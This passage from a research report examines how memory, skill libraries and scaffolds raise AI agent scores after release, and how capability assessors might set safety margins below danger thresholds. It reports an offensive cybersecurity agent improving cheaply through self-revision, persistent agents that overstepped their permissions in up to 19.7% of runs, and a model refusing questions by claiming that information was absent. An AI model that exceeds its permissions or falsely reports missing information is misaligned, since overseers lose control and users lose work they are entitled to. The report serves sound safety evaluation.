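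The cost result is convincing for a conversation that fits in the context and gets only 152 questions, but the accuracy trend is less convincing. Mem0's four-point lead with GPT-4o-mini is about six questions in a single run, which could easily be chance. Its lead also went from +4 points to −12 and then to 0, rather than declining steadily. Zep was furthest behind with the middle model and closest with the strongest.

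*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested more systems and found that the trend depends on the baseline. It compared eleven memory systems with a plain search of the raw history, using three models and three benchmarks of questions about past interactions. The table shows the memory systems' average lead over that search, in percentage points.

| Model | Lead over one round of search | Lead over two rounds of search |
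|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −5.2 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | −3.1 | −6.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −2.8 | −8.1 |

Memory systems seem to catch up with one round of search as models improve, but they fall further behind two rounds, because the stronger models benefited much more from a second search. An assessor would already use the better search, so the two-round comparison in the right-hand column matters more for gains over the assessed level. Some of the GPT-5.6 Luna scores come from only about 100 questions, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

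Model families also differ in ways that have little to do with strength. *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) compared searching the raw history with reading all of it, about 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o-mini scored about the same with search (47.2%) as with the full history (49.8%). Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the full history, by 70% to 56%, and Claude Sonnet did better with search, by 44.7% to 14.0%. Given the full history, Sonnet refused to answer 188 of 300 questions, typically claiming that the information wasn't there. When Wang cut the history to about 47,000 tokens, Sonnet's score with the full text rose to 38%, still below search.

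Anyone who tested memory with only one of these models would have reached a different conclusion about which method is best. The search software also affects the results. On 88 questions, Mem0 beat a plain search by 72.7% to 61.4%, but when Wang changed only the embedding model, the plain search scored 73.9%.

These three comparisons mostly measure recall of what someone said in a conversation, which is a different ability from getting better at tasks through experience. An agent can remember that a customer prefers store credit and still split the next refund wrongly. A strong model can read a conversation that fits in its context, but it has to work out a lesson about refunds from attempts, and reading old transcripts may not be enough. He and colleagues tested memories of past tasks, with mixed results, but they used only the small Qwen3.5-4B, so their test can't show a trend across models.

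### Systems that need a strong model

A weak model may do worse with a complicated scaffold than with a plain command line, because it has to choose among tools, divide up the work and notice when part of the system has returned nonsense. Goemans and colleagues argue that basic aids bring diminishing returns as models improve, but that complex systems with many steps and tools can bring increasing returns when paired with a very capable model. They cite Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a model with tools such as a debugger and was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. The example shows that a complex system can extend what a model does, but it doesn't compare weaker and stronger models in the same system, so the claim of increasing returns remains mostly untested.

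Hu and colleagues repeated their comparison on ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, and on GitTaskBench, a set of varied tasks that use existing code. On ProgramBench, weaker models gained no more from OpenCode than stronger ones did, and only the latest models could use it consistently. On the full set of 200 programs, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1% to 52.5%. On SWE-bench Pro, it had raised their scores by only 2.7 and 0.6 points, respectively.

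Subagents for specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 points for Qwen and 4.5 for DeepSeek. Subagents for general roles, such as architecture design, lowered both models' scores. Compressing the context also lowered them, probably because it removed requirements the agent still needed.

Even simple changes can help a strong model on a long, open-ended task. Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a prompt that led a smaller model to write poems to a hidden judge's taste, and it could request a limited number of scores from the judge. When it could request up to 10,000 scores, it tended to stop long before using them all. Two changes together roughly doubled its result. A general prompt told it that near-perfect scores were possible and advised it to keep trying different hypotheses. The scaffold also replaced the agent with a fresh copy whenever it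 submitted an answer, and gave the copy a summary and all the earlier results.

Forcing the agent to continue worked badly. When the scaffold required it to use 95% of its scores, it wasted many by retesting old prompts in large batches.

With only the sentence about what was possible, the prompt also raised GPT-5.5's result from 0.13 to 0.41 on a normalised scale. But that sentence is a hint, because someone working on an unsolved problem doesn't know that a near-perfect solution exists. The experiment also started from a default agent and had no weaker model for comparison, so it shows that strong models can leave a lot of ability unused, but not whether they leave more unused than weak models do.

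### Better writers and better readers

Stronger models may also write better memories. In Peng's study, GPT-4o-mini answered 78% of the questions from its own Mem0 store and 89% from one written by Claude Opus 5.5. With Zep, the same change of writer raised its score from 43% to 66%. Using a stronger model to read the store helped less. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 45% from the Zep store that GPT-4o-mini had written, because it couldn't recover facts that the store had left out. But a stronger writer didn't always produce a better store. All three readers did slightly worse with GPT-6 Luna's Mem0 store than with GPT-4o-mini's.

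Guan and colleagues found a similar difference in skill libraries. Over 500 tasks, GPT-4o wrote 384 skills, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 and used its skills more often. A model graded the skills, giving GPT-4o's an average score of 5.7 and GPT-5.3-Codex's an average of 7.9. In an online discussion, Guan and colleagues said that stronger models benefit more reliably from maintaining skills.

Their results support the claim about library quality better than the claim about benefit. Experience raised scores by 9.8 points for GPT-5.3-Codex, 7.7 for GPT-4o and 5.8 for Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest starting score of the three. These gains also include the effect of keeping earlier tasks in context. The test that found no added benefit from the skills themselves covered only the two stronger models, so the results don't show whether those models gain more from their skills than GPT-4o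 does.

*SkillLearnBench* (2026) found that machine-written skills helped, but that switching to a stronger model did not always bring them closer to human-written ones. In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a benchmark of data analysis over time, memory kept helping a large Qwen model. The smaller Gemma-4-31B gained from memory at first but later did worse with it than without it.

Weaker models often gain the most from memory or scaffolds written by stronger ones. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had other models, many of them stronger, build scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, and its average accuracy rose from 48.8% to 76.3%. At the simulated bank, Mistral Large likewise gained much more from Claude Sonnet 5's memory than Sonnet gained from Mistral's. When a developer upgrades an agent's model, the new model normally both writes and uses the notes. It writes more useful notes but needs them less, so the total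 gain could rise or fall.

In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same unchanged memory, so that differences in their gains would not come from differences in how the memory was written. Their system, Recuris, had built it from the failures of another model, the mid-sized Doubao-2.0-Pro. The memory contains skills and rules for keeping a checked list of what remains to be done.

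On SkillFlow, where related tasks share a procedure, the four smallest models gained at most 3.4 points, while Qwen3.6-27B gained 16.6 and Qwen3.6-35B gained 13.5. These small models apparently couldn't carry out the procedures even when they had them. On customer requests to a simulated shop, gains didn't consistently rise with model strength. The 3-billion-parameter Granite model gained 13.4 points and Qwen3.6-35B gained 0.3, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained 17.8 and Claude Opus 5 15.6.

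Two things make the large gains for the frontier models less impressive. First, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.3% without the memory, almost 10 points below the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. This suggests that the starting set-up suited it badly, perhaps partly because each model also played the customer. An assessor who noticed this would probably have fixed some of the problem before recording an assessed level. Second, 28 of the 114 shop tasks had also been used to build or select the memory.

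### Why the direction can change

Suppose a model solves a share a of its tasks with a plain scaffold, and a better scaffold or memory fixes a share f of its failures without causing new ones. The gain is

(1 − a) · f

If f stays the same, the gain in points shrinks as the model improves, because fewer failures are left. If stronger models also use the scaffold better, f rises and the gain can grow for a while. For instance, with f = 0.4a, the gain is 3.6 points for a model that solves 10% of its tasks, 10 points at 50%, and 3.6 points again at 90%. The DeepSeek results on SWE-bench Pro also show the largest gains in the middle.

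But a lack of remaining failures can't explain the end of that curve, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 33.7% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks with Mini-SWE-agent, and switching to OpenCode barely raised that score. OpenCode helped the same model a good deal on ProgramBench. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models on bug-fixing tasks like those in SWE-bench, so the models already follow the routine that a scaffold would supply. If so, gains may shrink on each kind of task as developers start training for it, and return on less familiar kinds.

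Whether stronger models seem to gain less also depends on how the gain is measured. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Recuris wrote its memory from failed attempts at the same task, and the per-attempt success rate of all ten models rose by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Granite rose from 0.6% to 3.1% and Claude Opus 5 from 84.6% to 88.4%. The gain in percentage points hardly depended on the model's strength. Relative to its starting success rate, Granite gained far more than Claude, but Claude's failures fell by 25% and Granite's by only 2.5%.

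### What would settle the question

There is fairly good evidence that general coding scaffolds help stronger models less on familiar bug-fixing tasks. For agents that learn from experience, the evidence is too mixed to predict whether stronger models will gain more or less. Most studies compare models from different families, use a mechanism tuned on one of them, or start from a scaffold that suits some models much better than others. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, gained more with the newer of two Claude models mainly because its starting scaffold was weak.

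A better experiment would give several successive models from one developer the same mechanism, such as a memory of lessons from past tasks. Researchers would tune the mechanism for each model with the same budget, since prompts written for an old model can limit a new one's performance. They would also put the same effort into finding each model's best scaffold with an empty store, and measure the mechanism's gain over that baseline. If the gain falls from one model to the next, the benefit of the mechanism is fading, whether or not its gain over a weak starting agent also falls.

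Testing whether stronger models gain less requires tasks that are new to the models, related enough that experience can help, and hard enough that even the strongest model often fails. *Continual Learning Bench* comes close to meeting these requirements. Its tasks in six fields share hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy, which an agent can discover only by keeping what it learned. It also measures learning separately from what the model could already do.

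The experiment would have to be large. With 500 tasks and success rates near 50%, each score has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If the four scores are independent, the difference in gain between two models has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so a fall in the gain from 10 points to 5 would be hard to tell from chance. Running every model on the same tasks and repeating each task several times would reduce the noise. Testing five or six successive models would make a steady trend easier to see than comparing only two.

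## Allowing for these gains in capability assessments

Assessors can't wait for such an experiment, because they have to judge a model before anyone has used it for long. If the model scores low enough on dangerous tasks, the developer releases it, and users then give it memory, skills and new scaffolds. In the earlier example, an assessor cleared a model that scored 45%, when the threshold for stronger safeguards was 48%. That margin was enough only if users could add less than 3 points. Too small a margin lets a dangerous model through, but the developer also shouldn't make it so large that it restricts models that would have stayed below the threshold.

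### Gains measured in training compute

A gain of 10 points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with 10 points on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put such gains on one scale. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain score with a new scaffold, and without the scaffold a model would need training compute C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

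C′ / C

If the plain model would need five times as much training compute to catch up, the gain is 5.

They estimated these ratios from other researchers' published results. One example is Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), a scaffold that tries several actions at each step, tests them and explores the promising ones further. GPT-3.5 with LATS did better on HumanEval than GPT-4 with a plain prompt. GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much compute to train, so the ratio for LATS is more than 10. LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

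"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the techniques it surveyed improved performance as much as a more than 5-fold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than 20-fold increase. Many of these techniques involve fine-tuning, so they don't apply to a frozen model. Among those that leave the weights alone, asking a model to reason step by step matched a more than 9-fold increase on many benchmarks. Allowing extra attempts could help much more. A small version of AlphaCode, a programming model, beat a version trained with 100 times as much compute when the small version could write 1,000 times as many candidate programs.

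Developers know roughly how their models improve with training compute, so they could use a figure like this to treat a model as if they had trained it with five times as much. But the unit doesn't work for the gains that matter most here. A model wouldn't know that a particular shop refunds gift cards separately, however much compute went into training it. Davidson and colleagues point out that it isn't meaningful to compare an agent that can store memories, run code or browse the web with a raw model that can do none of these. They suggest comparing two agents instead, but found little data for this.

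The estimates can also be very sensitive to how much they assume scores rise with training compute. On HotpotQA, LATS scored 39 points higher than ReAct, while GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with plain prompting. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, the gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the difference between the two models had been 20 points, the same calculation would give 89. On a test where extra training barely helps, even a modest improvement produces a huge ratio. One estimate for a set of mathematics problems was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues call the group of results that includes it partly implausible.

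### Inference, systems and asset gains

Goemans and colleagues sort later gains by what the user adds. An inference gain comes from more computation while the model is working, such as longer reasoning or more attempts. A systems gain comes from what someone builds around the model, including tools, scaffolds and self-improvement schemes. An asset gain comes from something the testers didn't have, such as classified data or specialised equipment.

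Inference gains should be the easiest to predict, because performance often rises with computation along a fairly regular curve. They can be large enough to change how models rank. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, which is generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Systems gains are harder to extrapolate, since one new tool can suddenly improve performance. With asset gains, outsiders may not even be able to tell how much the model can do today.

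Stored memory is mostly a systems gain, but some of it resembles an asset gain. If an agent learns from its own failures, an assessor can reproduce the gain by letting a copy practise. But an expert might add private knowledge of a dangerous task to an agent's memory, much as the bank's agent received corrections. An assessor could then reproduce the gain only with the same knowledge.

Nobody can find the highest score a model could ever reach, so Goemans and colleagues propose the narrower question of what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. An assessor can at least try to answer that by experiment.

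### What $36 of computation added

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on an H100 (a high-end AI chip), at a cost of less than $36. The attacker had no outside help or stronger model. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model, and worked on InterCode CTF, a set of security exercises from a competition for high school students. Each exercise requires the agent to find a hidden piece of text, so it can check immediately whether it has succeeded.

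The researchers varied five things: the number of attempts, the number of steps per attempt, the prompt, the agent's workflow and the model's weights. To improve the prompt, the model read its last failed attempt and added advice for the next one, much as Reflexion does. To improve the workflow, the model proposed new versions of the scaffold and tested them on 54 practice exercises. To change the weights, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful attempts, so that method falls outside the frozen-model gains discussed here.

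The starting agent solved 58% of the 36 test exercises in a single attempt. The best method, rewriting the prompt after each failure, raised success within the budget by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%. It beat plain retries, whereas on HumanEval retries did better than Reflexion. This is perhaps because the security agent got a reliable signal of success, while Reflexion had to rely on tests it wrote itself.

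The gain was largest in environments that could reset, where the agent could retry from the same starting point as often as the budget allowed and needed only one success. Some real systems keep their state between attempts, for instance by locking an account after several failures. For these, Wei and colleagues counted only one attempt, so the agent had to improve beforehand. Practising and testing new workflows takes a lot of computation, and the agent improved less when the budget was small.

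Much of the rise to 81% therefore comes from allowing more attempts, which many assessors already do. Wei and colleagues list earlier assessments that gave a model 10, 12 or 30 attempts per task, including Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30. None of the assessments on their list let the agent rewrite its prompt or workflow. Compared with an assessment that included retries, the gain would have been well below 40%. Wei and colleagues also chose the best setting for each method by its score on the same 36 exercises, which probably inflates the gain a little. The experiment shows that useful improvements can be very cheap, but it used a fairly weak model on easy exercises, so it doesn't show how much a frontier model would gain.

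### Carrying a gain over to another score

Suppose an assessor has measured 30% on a dangerous task and wants to use a gain from another experiment to judge how far that might rise. Adding the points directly can give impossible results, such as 110% for a model that starts at 80%. Odds avoid this. If an agent succeeds with probability p, its odds of success are p / (1 − p). A gain multiplies the odds by some factor f, and the new probability is

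f · p / (1 − p + f · p)

In the held-out experiment by Darzi and colleagues, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 57.4% to 65.2%, which raised its odds of success from 1.35 to 1.87, a factor of 1.39. The table applies this factor and three others to the assessed 30%.

| Measured rise | Start → end | Odds multiplied by | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darzi and colleagues, held-out programming tasks | 57.4% → 65.2% | 1.39 | 37% |
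| Darwin Gödel Machine, from its bare first scaffold | 20% → 50% | 4.0 | 63% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, compared with Anthropic's scaffold | 49% → 50% | 1.04 | 31% |
| Wei and colleagues, repeated attempts allowed | 58% → 81% | 3.1 | 57% |

Multiplying the odds of a 30% score by 4 gives 63%, but this is misleading because it counts the gain from a good scaffold twice. Most of the fourfold increase comes from raising the Darwin Gödel Machine's score from 20% with its first scaffold to 49%, the level of Anthropic's hand-written one, which multiplies the odds by 3.84. The remaining rise to 50% multiplies them by 1.04. An assessor who got 30% with a good scaffold has already made the larger improvement, so only the factor of 1.04 is left to apply.

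The small factor of 1.39 is uncertain. A score of 50% on 200 tasks could easily be off by 7 points in either direction, which would put the result anywhere from 25% to 37%. The factor may also count some elicitation twice, since that experiment started from a simple scaffold too.

There is some reason to measure these gains in odds rather than percentage points. In the three other combinations of model and benchmark that Darzi and colleagues tested, the same method multiplied the odds of success by 1.39, 1.41 and 1.55, although the starting scores ranged from 22% to 82%. But these were all short programming problems with unit tests. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains shrank to factors of 1.3 or 1.06 when its scaffolds were moved between benchmarks or models. The gains could also be quite different on tasks that have no reliable test of success or need knowledge the model lacks.

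The calculation also assumes that every task has the same 30% chance of success. If the agent always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, multiplying the odds on each task leaves the success rate at 30%. The table shows how much the choice of baseline matters, but none of its factors is a forecast for another task.

### Ways to set the margin

The simplest approach is a fixed buffer. Davidson and colleagues suggest triggering protective measures at a capability level below the dangerous one, for instance by lowering the success rate at which a task counts as passed, or the number of tasks a model has to pass. The developer can set the buffer in advance, before a promising product creates pressure to shrink it. The buffer also allows for methods that can't be tested because they haven't been invented yet.

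The buffer's size is hard to choose. With a danger threshold of 48%, a buffer based on the factor of 1.39 would trigger safeguards at 40%. One based on the factor of 4 would trigger them at 19%, which could apply them to many harmless models. A buffer of a few points might be enough for tasks like METR's, where switching to two commercial scaffolds brought no clear gain, but far too small for a task where a simple tool is missing. The same number of points also represents different gains at different scores. Going from 45% to 50% multiplies the odds by 1.22, while going from 90% to 95% multiplies them by 2.11.

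An assessor can measure part of the gain directly by testing the model with a filled memory store and again with an empty one, using the same scaffold. The assessor would first let the agent fill the store by practising on related tasks, and would keep the test tasks out of it. The difference in performance includes the effects of the agent searching, misreading or ignoring its notes.

One filled store can't represent all the stores that different users build, though. It may have been filled through the wrong kind of practice, or saved after the gains had started to decay. Testing at several points during practice would help, as would trying stores written by other models, since Mistral Large did much better with Claude's memory than with its own. The assessor should also keep the empty-store result, because a bad memory can lower a capable model's score and make it look safe.

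Alternatively, the assessor could give the agent the same self-improvement budget as a plausible user, let it use that budget for retries, practice or rewriting its scaffold, and then test the result on fresh tasks. This ties the margin to someone's actual resources and can reveal interactions that separate tests would miss, such as a new tool that makes stored lessons more useful. Wei and colleagues did something close to this, and they recommend that every assessment at least increase the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and show that it has done so.

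A budget that is plausible for one user may be too small to show what users can achieve by sharing scaffolds. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search cost about $22,000, several hundred times as much as the $36 experiment. Few users would pay that much, but once someone publishes the finished scaffold, others pay only to run it. The relevant budget is therefore the most that anyone who shares the result might spend. Even with a large budget, an assessor learns little about tasks where the agent can't tell whether it has succeeded, because the search needs a way to score results. If the assessor has to build the scoring system, its quality may matter more than the amount of computing time.

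Extrapolation from a trend costs the least, because it uses results the assessor already has. For repeated attempts, Wei and colleagues cite earlier work that found a curve of roughly this form:

share solved after k attempts ≈ exp(−a · k^(−b))

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data. The curve rises quickly at first and then flattens. It can help an assessor who can afford ten attempts per task estimate the result of a hundred.

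Such a forecast is unreliable when it is based on too few measurements. On the four WebArena sites discussed earlier, the agent solved 64.3% of tasks in one attempt and 73.6% within eight. The curve fitted to these two results predicts 81% after 64 attempts. The simple model with two kinds of task, in which the agent never solves 26.4% of the tasks, fits both results exactly but predicts 73.6% after 64 attempts. The assessor would need to run more attempts to tell which prediction is right. Scaffolds and memory have no accepted curve, and a trend in published scores combines the effects of better scaffolds with those of better models and weak starting points.

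The most defensible margin probably combines these approaches. Developers can test agents with filled memory and skill stores and a budget for self-improvement to measure what people can do with known methods, then use trends to estimate the results of more attempts. A fixed buffer can cover new methods and private knowledge. If a developer runs these tests and then subtracts the whole gain measured in past experiments instead of a fixed buffer, it counts the same improvements twice.

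### What developers report

Companies' written policies mostly leave this margin undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. One criterion covers how a policy accounts for improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and scaffolds. Seven companies scored 10% or less on it, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50% each. Under its policy, Anthropic accounts for widely available improvements when it determines what a model can do. Microsoft commits to assessing progress in fine-tuning and tools.

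The companies did somewhat better on elicitation, where OpenAI scored 90% and Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, but five scored zero. The policies also rarely put numbers on their danger thresholds. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for this, often because they used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. A company can't lower a threshold by 5 points unless the threshold is a number. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments and relied partly on judgement, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests.

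OpenAI states in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied the model's release in July, that it tried different scaffolds and prompts "where relevant". It calls its test results a lower bound because longer runs, fine-tuning or other scaffolds could bring out more capability. This description of the problem is accurate, but it does not include an estimate of how much more they could bring out.

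Some capability assessments have used extensive elicitation. OpenAI's policy has two danger levels, High and Critical, and the company rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity. To check whether it was Critical, OpenAI ran the model in a research scaffold that pursued many lines of investigation in parallel, sometimes for several days. The model made real progress but produced no result at the Critical level. A rating based on such a test already includes large gains from inference compute and a good scaffold, so an attacker with ordinary tools could add less.

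For one set of security tasks, OpenAI used a narrower measure, the average success rate of single attempts over three runs. It wanted to know how consistent the model was and whether an attacker could succeed without making enough attempts to be noticed. This measure is sensible for systems that keep their state, but for systems that reset, the share of tasks solved at least once would be closer to what an attacker could achieve. The descriptions of the biology and cybersecurity tests don't mention an agent that starts with lessons stored from earlier tasks.

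OpenAI's models decline to answer some dangerous questions, which lowers their scores, so the company also reports a score that counts every refusal as a success. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that model answered 63.3% of one set of biology questions correctly, or 90.0% with refusals counted. This adjustment moved the model above the 80% threshold that OpenAI uses for comparison. The system card includes no similar adjustment for memory or for scaffolds that users might build later.

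On another biology test, the adjusted score was 45.4% and the threshold was 54%. To cross it, the odds would have to rise by a factor of 1.41, which is about the size of the gains Darzi and colleagues measured on programming tasks. Crossing it would change nothing in this case, because OpenAI already treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology, but gains of this size can matter for a model near a threshold.

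In late September 2026, OpenAI added a section on "dots" to its report. Dots are agents based on GPT-6 Astra that run all the time. Each has its own computer in the cloud, handles recurring work and can delegate to other agents. They resemble the long-running agents in this report much more than a model in a short test does. OpenAI tested how their persistence affects safety. The share of runs in which the agent moderately overstepped its permissions rose from 8.6% with five tasks between the first and the last to 19.7% with ten.

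For dangerous capabilities, OpenAI carried over the model's existing ratings and referred readers to the original tests. This is reasonable if the scaffolds in those tests were at least as good as the new product and if accumulated experience adds little. The section gives no results for checking either condition. GPT-6 Astra was already rated Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level, so a gain couldn't change that rating. It was rated High in biology, where a gain could still raise its rating. The model was also below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which the section's capability ratings for dots omit.
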